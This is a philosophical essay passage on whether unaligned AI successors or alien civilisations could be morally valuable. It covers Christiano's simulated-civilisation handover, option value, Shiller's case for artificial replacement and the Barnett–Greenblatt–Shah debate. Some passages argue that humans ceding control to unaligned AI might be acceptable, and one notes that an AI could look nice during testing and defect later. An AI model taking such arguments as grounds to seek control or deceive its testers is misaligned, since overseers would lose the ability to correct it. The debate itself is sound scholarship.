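Christiano suggests that it is just as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations as to children. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through space maximising profit, or some remnant of profit that no longer buys anything. He thinks the value of this outcome isn't obvious, though he doesn't claim it would be worthless, and he considers both comparisons crude. He worries that developers will be able to build AI systems that are very good at winning sympathy. A PepsiCo-like AI might then seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted that it should run things would look like a moral monster.

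We could also make the opposite mistake, since humans have often been terrible to creatures that deserved better. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned systems threaten humanity. Keeping such a system out of power might mean confining it or rewriting what it wants, and we would consider either a grave wrong if someone did it to a human. An AI's moral status may therefore limit what we can rightly do to stop it from ruling.

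### Trading places with aliens

Christiano thinks an unaligned AI could be a good successor, though some people who work on alignment disagree. His first argument is the golden rule. He wants to relieve suffering even when the people he helps can offer nothing in return, largely because he would have wanted their help if the situations were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would be uneasy if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri. If AI is hard to align, our relationship to an unaligned AI may be like our relationship to an alien civilisation, except that we have all the power because we got here first. We could use that power to prevent it from existing, but we might then die out or end up with some other AI that pleases nobody. Christiano thinks a considerate civilisation might prefer to step aside.

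This argument is strongest if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, so that we might just as easily have been in its place. Christiano therefore imagines a case where that is nearly true. Suppose we simulate the Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent civilisation. Shortly before its members reach our level of maturity, we show them the real world and give them control of it.

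This would make sense only if the simulated people were better placed than we are, and Christiano thinks they would be. They would run on computers, perhaps at a thousand times our speed, so ecological collapse could not easily destroy them. They also wouldn't think much more slowly than any AI they built, which should make it easier to align. They would share neither our ancestors nor our history, so this is a version of future B that specifies where its rulers came from.

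If every civilisation did the same, each would give up its own planet and receive another from a civilisation that had simulated it. Christiano calls this an interstellar shuffle, and thinks it would be much better for everyone than each civilisation taking a 10 per cent chance of extinction. However, mean civilisations would cheat by keeping their own planet and accepting a second. He proposes testing the simulated people first, and handing over control only if they would themselves hand control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. If only one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take ten times the resources.

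The scheme also gives selfish people a reason to cooperate. They can't be sure they aren't in a simulation where someone is watching to see how kind they are, and if they are in one, being kind is how they get out.

Christiano calls the plan hideously intractable and "completely insane", and nobody is going to build an AI this way. The example is useful because a single good successor is enough to refute the claim that there can't be any. He adds that moral value probably doesn't depend on small details, such as whether the simulated planets are 10 per cent smaller than real ones. If so, there are probably many possible good successors, and the important question is which ones. But we can't infer much from the example about AI systems that companies train to do useful work, because those systems don't come from anything like the shared history that makes the golden rule persuasive.

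### Can anyone apply the test?

Several readers of the essay doubted that we could recognise a nice civilisation. One pointed out that niceness has to be selective. A civilisation that would give control to anyone is no better than a random one, because it would soon hand control to a random one. So we would have to check that the simulated people would check the people *they* simulated, and so on. The same reader argued that we know very little about how alien societies develop, so predicting what they would do may be about as hard as alignment. Anyone who could make such predictions might be able to use them to align an AI directly.

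Christiano replied that people who could rerun evolution could also run many experiments. They could put the aliens in many different situations, fake the results of any project that would take too much computing power to simulate, and recruit some of the aliens to explain the others. The reader answered that a perfectly simulated civilisation must have less computing power than the one simulating it, so we would eventually have to guess how the aliens would behave with more power than we had ever allowed them.

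Experiments would surely teach us a lot about aliens who didn't know about the test. But aliens who suspected a test would have every reason to behave well until they were in charge, and the scheme relies on making civilisations suspect one. Christiano concedes that his argument depends on whether it is possible to look nice and defect later. People who test AI systems face the same problem, and the simulation doesn't solve it.

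Another objection is that the question may be empty. Very few people would be happy with a boring AI civilisation, or with one that aimed to suffer as much as possible. One commenter concluded that calling an AI civilisation worthwhile already assumes that its values agree with ours on some level. An unaligned AI would then be morally valuable exactly when it was "in fact, aligned", whether or not its makers intended this.

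This is partly right. We can only judge a successor by standards we accept, so "good by our lights" will always be part of the test. But approving of someone's values is different from sharing them. You can be glad that your neighbours love their children without loving those children yourself, and you can admire a monastery you would hate to live in. Another commenter suggested asking whether you could imagine wanting what the AI wants if only inessential facts about you were different. The commenter admitted having no good account of which facts are essential, but the suggestion at least explains why a good successor's values might be very unlike ours, and why a torturer's values are unacceptable even if the torturer is human.

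### The value of waiting

Christiano thinks we should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people can keep thinking and hand over control later if that turns out to be right, whereas they can't undo a handover that went wrong. Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice *option value*.

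An example with made-up numbers shows how large it can be. Suppose a candidate successor has a 0.6 chance of being good. Its future is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. A future that humans keep directing is worth 0.7.

- **Hand over now:** 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- **Never hand over:** 0.7
- **Wait, find out whether the candidate is good, then choose:** 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

Waiting comes out best because people hand over only to a good candidate and otherwise fall back on an outcome worth 0.7. But waiting may be dangerous, for instance if a war breaks out in the meantime. If it adds a risk *r* of losing everything, its value drops to 0.88 × (1 − *r*), which is higher than the 0.6 from an immediate handover unless *r* is more than about 32 per cent.

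If an aligned AI is what allows people to wait, the candidate also fails Christiano's test, because nine-tenths of 0.88 is 0.79. To pass, it would need about an 86 per cent chance of being good, with the other numbers unchanged.

The weakest assumption is that people eventually judge correctly. If they are right only 80 per cent of the time about both good and bad candidates, waiting is worth 0.79, and the maximum extra risk they should accept falls to about 24 per cent. If they are right less than about 61 per cent of the time, they would do better to ignore their verdict and never hand over. Option value therefore depends heavily on people getting wiser while they wait, or at least better at examining AI systems.

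A bad successor may also be worse than nothing. One of Christiano's readers worried that an AI indifferent to suffering would create vast numbers of suffering minds if they made useful workers. Another pointed out that a worthless AI civilisation could spread across space that valuable alien life might otherwise have filled, and so be much worse than a nuclear war that killed only us. If a bad successor is worth −1, handing over now is worth only 0.2, and waiting is better unless it adds more than about a 77 per cent risk of losing everything.

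### Replacing ourselves on purpose

Christiano wants people to keep the option of stepping aside, and Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), thinks they should eventually take it. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. He also assumes that leaving out our worst traits will be fairly easy. Humans age, want things they can't have and are cruel to one another because evolution shaped them to survive and reproduce, not to be happy, and artificial creatures need not inherit any of these traits.

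The moral part of the argument starts from the principle, which most people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more, even if our choice also changes who those generations are. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit on the grounds that the people who suffer would not otherwise have been born. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to make future generations much better off when we can do so with little sacrifice. If our choices determine who will exist, we can't make any particular future person better or worse off. We can only choose between a population with better lives and a different population with worse ones, so a duty not to choose the worse lives looks the same as a duty to choose the better ones.

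Human lives are far from the best possible, and land, energy and effort are limited. Shiller concludes that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours, and which use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would dwindle over generations, and the last humans would have their artificial children for company. Shiller says that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing for the species to do, but not that anyone would be obliged to take part.

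Shiller considers the objection that human lives owe some of their depth to imperfection, because overcoming an obstacle is admirable only if it could have defeated you. He answers that artificial creatures could be imperfect too. This seems right, but it relies on his assumption that we choose the creatures' traits, and so can give them whatever turns out to make a life good. Nobody knows how to choose an AI's traits that reliably, and doing so would amount to solving alignment in the broad sense. His argument therefore doesn't support handing the world over to whatever AI we happen to build.

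It also relies on resources being scarce. On a crowded Earth, each human might take up resources that could support a better life, but this matters much less if civilisation can expand into space. An essay from the research organisation Forethought suggests a deal in which present values govern nearby space, while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Humans could then survive with only a tiny loss of total value.

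Shiller's thesis rests on the view that well-being matters equally whoever has it, and that we have reason to prefer a population with better lives even if nobody in the worse one would have been wronged. He leaves open whether this is because we should create as much well-being as possible. Cohen's bias towards keeping valuable things counts against replacing humanity with such a population. Shiller calls our attachment to our own species understandable but doubts that it has any weighty justification.

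### Are unaligned AI systems any worse than us?

Shiller's successors are paragons, but Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) defends AI systems that nobody managed to make good. Barnett asks what alignment is worth to a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being and doesn't care who enjoys it. On this view, whether AI systems share human preferences doesn't matter in itself. It is enough that they satisfy their own preferences, if those count, or that they are conscious and happy, if only happiness counts.

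Barnett finds two further reasons for valuing alignment weak, namely that aligned AI systems would be more likely to be conscious and that they would be more likely to want a universe full of conscious beings. Octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. That suggests consciousness isn't a rare accident, and most theories of it don't require anything biological. An AI with strange goals could also feel satisfaction at achieving them, and Barnett sees nothing more worthy in a human's desire for a luxury watch than in an AI's desire for a paperclip.

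Humans also show little interest in filling the universe with happy minds. Few are total utilitarians, and apart from having children, they seem to create conscious creatures mostly for food. Barnett expects humans with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Unaligned AI systems would probably learn from human data and pick up many of our moral concepts, so they might be more utilitarian than we are.

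He concludes that for a total utilitarian the value of alignment work is unclear and plausibly close to neutral. He also thinks alignment is clearly valuable to anyone who cares about people alive today, as he does, because those people don't want to die, and to anyone who wants to preserve the human species for its own sake, a position he rejects as speciesist. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he expects unaligned AI systems to join society and campaign for legal rights rather than overthrow governments by force. If he is right, far fewer people would die in the transition. But if an AI did seize power, that would be evidence about its values, so we couldn't assume it had the same mixture of concerns as the typical model.

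The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with Barnett in the comments. He expects nearly all value to come from agents who are deliberately trying to create it, and hardly any to arise as a by-product of economic activity. A computer that runs the best possible lives could contain far more well-being than one that designs chips and happens to enjoy it. Christiano had similarly argued in 2018 that if an AI wants certain things to exist and they happen to be conscious, the result probably won't be very valuable, because nobody is trying to make their experiences good.

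Greenblatt also thinks a minority of altruists could be enough. Suppose people who have thought carefully about ethics and want to use vast amounts of computation to do good own 10 per cent of the resources, while people who compete for status own the other 90 per cent. The status seekers might bid for land on Earth or the prettiest stars, so the altruists could buy most of the computation cheaply.

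Barnett answered that happiness counts just as much when someone creates it for selfish reasons, so an AI that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much to the total as one that gives the same experience to somebody else. Greenblatt responded that there are only around ten billion humans, and however much they indulge themselves, they can't use a galaxy's resources efficiently. He argued that selfish agents will therefore produce far fewer happy minds than agents who want there to be more of them. Barnett could reply that this counts against human control too, since a small, rich human population might contain less well-being than a huge population of poorer AI systems. On total utilitarian assumptions, the dispute then comes down to whether humans or unaligned AI systems would include more agents who deliberately create good lives.

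The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a toy model to argue that human values would produce a better future, by his own standards, than an unaligned AI's would. The model assumes that a million possible sets of values fit humanity's moral concepts, and that humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's. An aligned AI gives each human set equal weight, so his gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds *S* sets drawn at random from the million and weights them equally. His set has an *S*/1,000,000 chance of being included and would then get a weight of 1/*S*. Its average weight is therefore 1/1,000,000, so the aligned AI does a thousand times better by his standards.

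The result depends on drawing the AI's values at random. Suppose instead that AI systems trained on human writing take half of their values from the thousand that humans hold and the rest at random. Shah's values then get an average weight of about 1/2,000, and the aligned AI is only twice as good. How much this difference matters depends on how fragile value is, meaning how much goodness a small error in copying values destroys. The model works equally well for a sadist, whose values are among those humans hold but would probably be missed by a random draw. It therefore shows that people who want their own values to survive have reason to prefer AI systems that copy present values, but not that present values are good.

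Barnett objected that the same reasoning should make Shah worry about the next generation of humans. Utilitarianism barely existed five hundred years ago, so it could disappear again even without AI. Shah accepted that it would be bad if future humans came to glorify war and slavery, but thought they would still share more of his background than an unaligned AI would. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge on views close to his own, and expects less agreement with AI systems, whose training may give them odd and very specific values. Both judge the future by what they would endorse after reflection. This standard differs from the plain total utilitarianism that Barnett set out to test, and it favors human control before considering how AI systems turn out.

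Their disagreement also affects the case for waiting. A commenter told Barnett that humans who solved alignment could still choose to let AI systems spread later. Barnett replied that this favours human values for no good reason. He argued that people alive today will be replaced in any case, either by younger humans as they die of old age or by AI systems that might also have helped them to live longer. Greenblatt restated the point more precisely, saying that an option is worth keeping only if those who will hold it are likely to use it well.

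If human-directed futures are worth only 0.3 in the earlier example, waiting and then choosing correctly is worth 0.72, which is still better than the 0.6 from handing over now. But future humans might learn that the candidate is good and still refuse to step aside. If the chance that they would keep control whatever they learned is more than about 29 per cent, handing over immediately is better. Barnett's pessimism about what humans would do with the universe, if correct, is therefore a serious objection to the option-value argument. If human-directed futures are worth 0.7, the risk of refusal doesn't justify an immediate handover, because even humans who never step aside would do better than 0.6.

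### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research company Emerj, thinks the goal of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that we would be glad for it to take over from us in steering the future of life. He emphasises that this successor should be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He sees humans as one stage in this growth and thinks it would be a loss if the process stopped with us.

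This requires a theory on which value lies in the growth of minds and their capacities, not only in their happiness. A total utilitarian would agree about consciousness but would value new powers only if they led to better lives. Defenders of the process account might like the open-endedness but would also want the successor to test its values. Faggella's two properties don't guarantee that it would. A conscious, endlessly inventive conqueror would have both, so we would also need to know what a successor wanted before judging it good enough.

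## Would goodness arise again if human civilisation were lost?

A war or a pandemic could also kill everyone and leave no successor. How much would be lost depends partly on whether anything good would appear again without us. If goodness is *contingent*, meaning that it depends on particular events that could easily have gone otherwise, it might never come back. But if there is *convergence*, a tendency for different starting points to lead to the same values, another species might eventually develop values much like ours.

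### A thousand shards of desire

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for contingency in three essays. In the earliest, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he asks why natural selection, whose only criterion is spreading genes, produced creatures with so many different aims. Hardly anyone cares about spreading their genes. People invented condoms, and they keep eating sweets even when sweets are bad for them.

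Yudkowsky answers that our distant ancestors weren't clever enough to pursue reproduction as a goal. An animal can't work out that a youngster who eats fat in autumn is more likely to survive the winter, but it doesn't need to if it likes fat. Selection therefore favoured brains that found things such as food, sex, nests and alliances rewarding, because animals that sought them tended to leave more offspring. In this way the single criterion of reproduction "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". When early humans became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already liked. Biologists worked out the modern idea of genetic fitness only in the last century, far too late for it to become an instinct.

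In *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* (2008), Yudkowsky explains how selection could have produced love, one of the shards. Parents who looked after their children had more descendants, but they felt love for the child rather than an interest in its genes, which is why people can love adopted children just as much. Friendship began among hunter-gatherers who needed allies. Because people are good at telling true friends from fair-weather ones, being a true friend was an advantage. Gandhi's nonviolence is harder to explain. Yudkowsky suggests that the human habit of arguing about what people should do, combined with empathy, a sense of fairness and a liking for simple rules, eventually led some people to conclude that you shouldn't hurt anyone.

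Some of this is guesswork. For example, Yudkowsky suggests that people find flowers beautiful because healthy flowers signalled fertile land, a claim that seems hard to check. The broad account doesn't depend on such details, though.

In the essay, a dialogue, one speaker is amazed that a process as brutal as natural selection could have produced anything as lovely as love. The other replies that we admire love because we are creatures who love, and that if selection had given us other drives, we would presumably have looked back on those with the same satisfaction. They eventually agree to call love a "moral miracle", meaning that it is wonderful by the standards of the morality that evolved with it, although nothing about it is physically surprising.

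### Fragile value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth". He accepts that a good future may not look human, and would be delighted by a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he worries that leaving out even one part of human value can ruin everything else.

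A mind that had nearly all of our values but never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might care about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about whether it had really done so, and would spend eternity enjoying achievements that never happened. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

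Yudkowsky disputes the objection that any successful mind would have boredom because it is useful. He argues that a mind with a fixed goal would explore only as much as exploring helped it reach that goal, and then repeat the best option it had found. Human boredom, by contrast, makes us want novelty for its own sake.

These examples show that some gaps would be fatal, but not that another evolved species would be likely to have them. Each example also imagines a single mind in charge of everything, whereas the many individuals in a civilisation would probably not all have the same gap. If *Thou Art Godshatter* is right, alien animals should also be too simple to aim at reproduction, so they would end up with a bundle of separate drives, as we did. They would have to explore without being able to calculate how much exploring was worthwhile, so some of them might well get bored. Yudkowsky's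 argument therefore applies more strongly to an artificial mind with one aim, such as his machine that turns everything into paperclips, than to whatever might evolve on another planet.

### The conscience of a bee

In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as ours, though its ideas of right and wrong might differ from ours. Such an animal enjoys the company of its fellows and sympathises with them. Hunger may sometimes be stronger than sympathy, but hunger passes and is hard to recall, while the social instinct is always there. So when the animal remembers taking a companion's food, it no longer feels the hunger and regrets what it did. Once it has language, its community can also tell it how to behave, and habit strengthens its obedience.

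But Darwin didn't expect every such animal to have our morality. If people grew up in the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would consider it "a sacred duty" to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of stopping them.

According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, *The Times* condemned Darwin's theory for undermining the foundations of social order. The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that virtue would not survive if people generally accepted it, and Darwin replied that he hoped few people's belief in virtue was so weak. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made the better objection that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution to overpopulation. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Sidgwick could still be right if bees that reasoned for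 long enough would give up the killing, but even for humans it is uncertain how far reflection can take anyone from their starting point.

The philosopher Sharon Street uses similar examples in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). If we had evolved more like lions, men would often have felt that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers would not have held it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we would have cared about our own survival only as far as it was useful to the community. Street accepts that people can reject such feelings on reflection, but she thinks that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have been too.

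She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of how anyone feels about them, even after careful thought. She asks realists whether natural selection has anything to do with these truths. If it doesn't, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We would arrive only by luck. Reasoning can't fix this, because we can only test some of our values against others, and selection has shaped them all.

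Realists can instead say that our ancestors did better *because* they saw what was truly valuable. Street thinks it is simpler to say that people who valued their children raised more of them, which would have happened whether or not children were valuable independently of what anyone felt. She concludes that value came from valuing, and that "[b]efore life began, nothing was valuable."

Realists have answered both halves of the dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that evolved attitudes track moral facts are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one half of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true, and the other half if it is false. Either way, evolution raises no new problem for realists, so it doesn't refute realism on its own.

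### The good and the motive to pursue it

The claim that goodness depends on humanity could mean that what is good depends on us, or that only the motive to pursue the good depends on us, so that without us nobody would pursue it. Whether moral realism is true matters a great deal to the first reading but not to the second.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare Street's view to what most people think about etiquette. If our attitudes had been different, etiquette would have been different too, and nobody would have been making a mistake. Similarly, if Street is right, intelligent bees who killed their brothers might be doing nothing wrong by any standard that applied to them, as long as their approval of the killing survived their own scrutiny. Some things would then become good, in a sense, wherever creatures began to value anything. But we might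 find what those creatures valued worthless or horrible, and we have only our own standards for deciding how hard to work to prevent our extinction.

If moral realism is true, the bees are wrong to kill their brothers even if every bee in the galaxy approves. It would have been wrong before humans existed, and the difference between good and bad would remain after human extinction, just as arithmetic would.

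But this is little comfort, because a moral truth that nobody acts on doesn't help anyone. To be confident that goodness would return, a realist also has to believe that other minds would discover the truth and care about it. If Artiga is right about tracking, that may help with discovery, although the attitudes of other species might track the moral facts less well than ours do. Moral mistakes may also be harder to notice than mistakes in arithmetic, since aliens who are wrong about how to treat the powerless may never suffer for it, while bad sums would make their bridges fall down.

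Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the claim about motive, which a moral realist can accept. He says that good things come about because someone who values them acts to create them, and that these values "do not emerge in all possible minds".

### Why cooperation would probably evolve again

The case for convergence starts with biology. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and birds, bats and insects each evolved wings, because similar problems tend to have similar solutions. Any species that lives in groups has the problem of getting its members to help one another without being exploited. Biologists know several ways in which selection can solve this problem, none of which requires a human brain. It can favour animals that help their relatives, repay help or protect a good reputation, and groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that don't.

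*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Imagine two pairs of equally skilled foragers. In each pair, one forager has a lucky day and the other finds nothing. In the first pair, the lucky forager shares and both survive. When their luck reverses, the other shares in return and both survive again. In the second pair, the lucky forager keeps everything and the other starves. The survivor later has a bad day and starves too, because nobody is left to help.

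You lose little by sharing in this example because a tenth meal is worth much less to you than a first. Vallstrom calls this diminishing returns (economists would say diminishing marginal utility) and thinks it will make societies more cooperative as they get richer. In Vallstrom's simulations, individuals offer each other splits of a prize, and the most cooperative ones get more cooperative partners. Offers settle at about half the prize, or higher if having a good partner also increases what the proposer gains.

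The evidence from experiments on people is mixed. When more money is at stake, people reject unfair offers less often. Vallstrom counts this as a sign of cooperation, though they may just want the money. People also tend to offer a smaller share of the money when the stakes are higher, and in some experiments they become more willing to lie.

Even if Vallstrom is right, the argument covers only partners who can help each other. A forager who shares food is insuring against a bad day, and gets no such insurance from sharing with someone who will never have food to spare. Selection for reciprocity therefore gives us reason to expect fairness among equals, but not care for the weak. Slave-owners, for example, have often cooperated very well with one another. Vallstrom expects old alien societies to help another old society that asked, if they could do so easily, but not to intervene everywhere.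 Vallstrom adds that we probably wouldn't blame them for failing to help the dinosaurs or the Neanderthals.

Darwin also thought that animals sympathise only with members of their own community, and even then not reliably. Herds sometimes drive out a wounded animal or gore it to death, which he called "almost the blackest fact in natural history". But he also reported that an explorer had found an old, completely blind pelican on a salt lake in Utah. It was very fat, so other pelicans must have been feeding it for a long time. Another observer had seen crows in India feeding blind companions. Darwin thought such cases were far too rare for any special instinct to have developed, which suggests that care for the weak can be a by-product of a more general sympathy. It could arise the same way in other species, but selection would do little to preserve it if it began to reduce the helpers' own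 survival or reproduction.

Hatred of pain is another likely case of convergence. As Street points out, a creature that enjoyed breaking its own bones would leave very few descendants. But hating your own pain doesn't necessarily lead to minding someone else's. A species that built a civilisation would probably love its young, treat useful partners fairly and want to avoid its own suffering. It is much less clear whether it would have any pity for strangers or other species.

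Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation than ours, but that chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a much less compassionate one (quoted in Maxime Riché, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, 2025). Others have argued that a species must become peaceful before it can settle other planets, because otherwise it would be too busy fighting. Tomasik answers that a species could also stop fighting through authoritarian rule, or through a fierce group loyalty that left outsiders with nothing.

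### Would anyone take our place?

Even if goodness could evolve again, that wouldn't help our part of the universe unless someone came to live here. On the lineage account, even their arrival wouldn't help, since they would not descend from us. Riché sets out two hypotheses: that other civilisations will take most of the resources humanity would have used, whether or not we ever leave Earth, and that they would do about as much good with those resources as we would. If both are true, human extinction would make little difference to how much good the universe contains in the long run. Riché infers that people who care impartially about the long-term future should then worry less about extinction and more about whether any civilisation humans create is good.

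In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché's best guess is that other civilisations would take 84 per cent of our share of cosmic resources, based on simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022. A more cautious figure, from a 2019 analysis by Lukas Finnveden, is 64 per cent.

Riché weights each possible universe by how much your decisions matter in it, so these figures aren't simply the probability that aliens would move in. How much your decisions matter depends on which decision theory you accept. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of your own action, while evidential decision theory also counts whatever your action is evidence for, including what any exact copies of you would do on distant planets. A universe with more civilisations will tend to contain more copies of you, so counting the copies gives crowded universes more weight, at least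 until the crowding leaves each civilisation with less room. If the copies don't count, the universes that matter most are those where humanity has the whole region to itself, because our descendants would gain most there. Riché finds that the hypothesis about resources is then mostly wrong. The 84 per cent should therefore give little comfort to anyone who doesn't count what their distant copies do.

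Nobody knows how common other civilisations are. Vallstrom cites a simulation in which 0.3 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way have a habitable planet that doesn't always keep the same side facing its star. With 100 to 400 billion stars in the galaxy, that would make between 300 million and 1.2 billion such planets. But we don't know how often they produce life, let alone a civilisation, and we have never seen any sign of one beyond Earth. This gap between the number of civilisations we might expect and the number we see is called the Fermi paradox.

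Experts disagree too. Riché quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. MacAskill thinks one could reasonably put a 90 per cent chance on aliens settling the star systems we would otherwise have settled, and the same chance on another technological species evolving if humans died out. That species could evolve on Earth, which Riché notes may stay habitable for another one or two billion years.

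Vallstrom has an unusual solution to the Fermi paradox. Because of diminishing returns, a rich and cooperative society may have no reason to colonise a whole galaxy, so the universe could be full of advanced societies that stayed near home. This makes decent aliens more likely to exist, but less likely to ever replace us.

### How much would be lost?

Suppose a human future would be worth 1. Suppose also that if we die out, another civilisation has a 0.8 chance of taking over the same region, and that its future would be worth half as much as ours.

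- **Expected value of the replacement:** 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- **Net loss from human extinction:** 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

The possibility of a replacement reduces the loss but doesn't come close to removing it. The table shows how the net loss changes with other assumptions. Two of the columns use Riché's figures, and the 0.1 column uses an arbitrary low figure.

| Value of the replacement (ours = 1) | 0.1 chance of replacement | 0.64 chance | 0.84 chance |
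|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (better than ours) | 0.85 | 0.04 | −0.26 (a gain) |
| 1 (as good as ours) | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 (nearly worthless) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| −0.5 (worse than nothing) | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.42 |

The number of alien civilisations matters a great deal if their futures would be about as good as ours, but hardly at all if Yudkowsky is right that a future without human values would be nearly worthless. How good their futures would be is therefore the more important unknown. It is also harder to estimate, because ours is the only civilisation anyone has seen.

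Riché starts from the view that we should assume humanity is typical until we have good evidence that it isn't. A later post in the series, *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, combines the two hypotheses into a figure of about 75 per cent, which would leave a net loss of roughly a quarter.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz are less optimistic about the replacements. They think that what we would want after reflection probably depends partly on human culture or the human brain, so a human future would probably suit us better than an alien one. But they also think powerful future agents are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad, which makes the bottom row of the table less plausible.

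The assumption that humanity is typical seems too generous to the aliens. It would be fair if we knew nothing about human values, but we know that we are judging by them. If Street is right, that gives human futures a real advantage by our standards, but the advantage may be smaller if realism is true, since we could be the ones who are mistaken. Humans have also practised factory farming and committed several genocides, so the top row of the table isn't absurd.

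All of these figures assume that humanity leaves the region empty. One of Christiano's readers warned that a worthless AI civilisation might fill it instead, as did a reply to the LessWrong question *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth…*. In the example above, the loss from such an AI would be the full 1, compared with 0.6 from a nuclear war that killed everyone. Riché therefore suggests a "Plan B" for AI safety, which would give early AI systems an active desire *not* to settle space. People could remove this desire once they had AI systems that would let humans correct them. If the attempt to build a good successor failed before then, there would still be room for another civilisation's successor.

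## Would descendants in control come to want what is good?

The comparisons with aliens gave a human future a value of 1, whatever people did with it. Those who want our descendants in charge often similarly assume that humans who survive and keep control will eventually get things right. If they don't, keeping control achieves much less than it seems to.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. *Surviving* (S) is the probability that humanity avoids extinction, permanent disempowerment and similar catastrophes this century. *Flourishing* (F) is how good the future would be on average if humanity avoids them, as a fraction of the best feasible future. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add (1 − S) × F, and making every surviving future as good as possible would add S × (1 − F).

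With MacAskill's earlier figures of 0.8 for S and 0.1 for F, improving the surviving futures gains 36 times as much as eliminating catastrophe. The ratio rises to 361 with 0.95 and 0.05, and to 9,801 with 0.99 and 0.01. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratios depend on pessimism about F. Improving the surviving futures gains more only if F is lower than S. An optimist who put F at 0.9 and S at 0.8 would expect eliminating catastrophe to gain more than twice as much.

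Here, a future is "a tenth as good" as the best feasible one, with a value of 0.1, if getting it for certain would be just as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Such a future could still be a wonderful place to live. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning against imagining low-scoring futures as barren, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future.

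### How a good future could lose most of its value

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and at peace, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and nature on Earth has recovered. Such a world could still contain a terrible mistake that nobody living there noticed. Its people might own conscious software. They might instead give every digital mind a vote and soon be outvoted, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. Or they might never settle beyond the Milky Way. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to scale, an ideal society that filled only one would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

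One way to understand this is to treat the value of a future as the product of several factors. Suppose a future scores 0.7 out of 1 on each of five factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity, scale and the treatment of digital minds. The average score is 0.7, but the product is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A single very low score can reduce the product even more, since a future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.03 on the fifth is worth only 0.03. Similarly, someone with good friends, enough money and interesting work may still have a bad life because of severe depression.

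In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75 per cent of the others is worth only slightly more, while one better than 99.9 per cent is worth about 0.48.

The independence assumption seems too pessimistic, because a society wise enough to answer one moral question correctly would probably do better on the others. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth 1/6, which is more than five times the value under independence but still far below 1. Factors can also partly make up for one another. For example, few people would call a happy but monotonous world worthless.

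Some moral views are easier to satisfy. On a view where value has a low upper limit and enough good can cancel out any amount of bad, a common-sense utopia may be nearly as good as a future can be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think few plausible views have both features. If they are right, few futures come close to the best possible, and people are unlikely to reach one unless they try to.

### Would people converge on the good?

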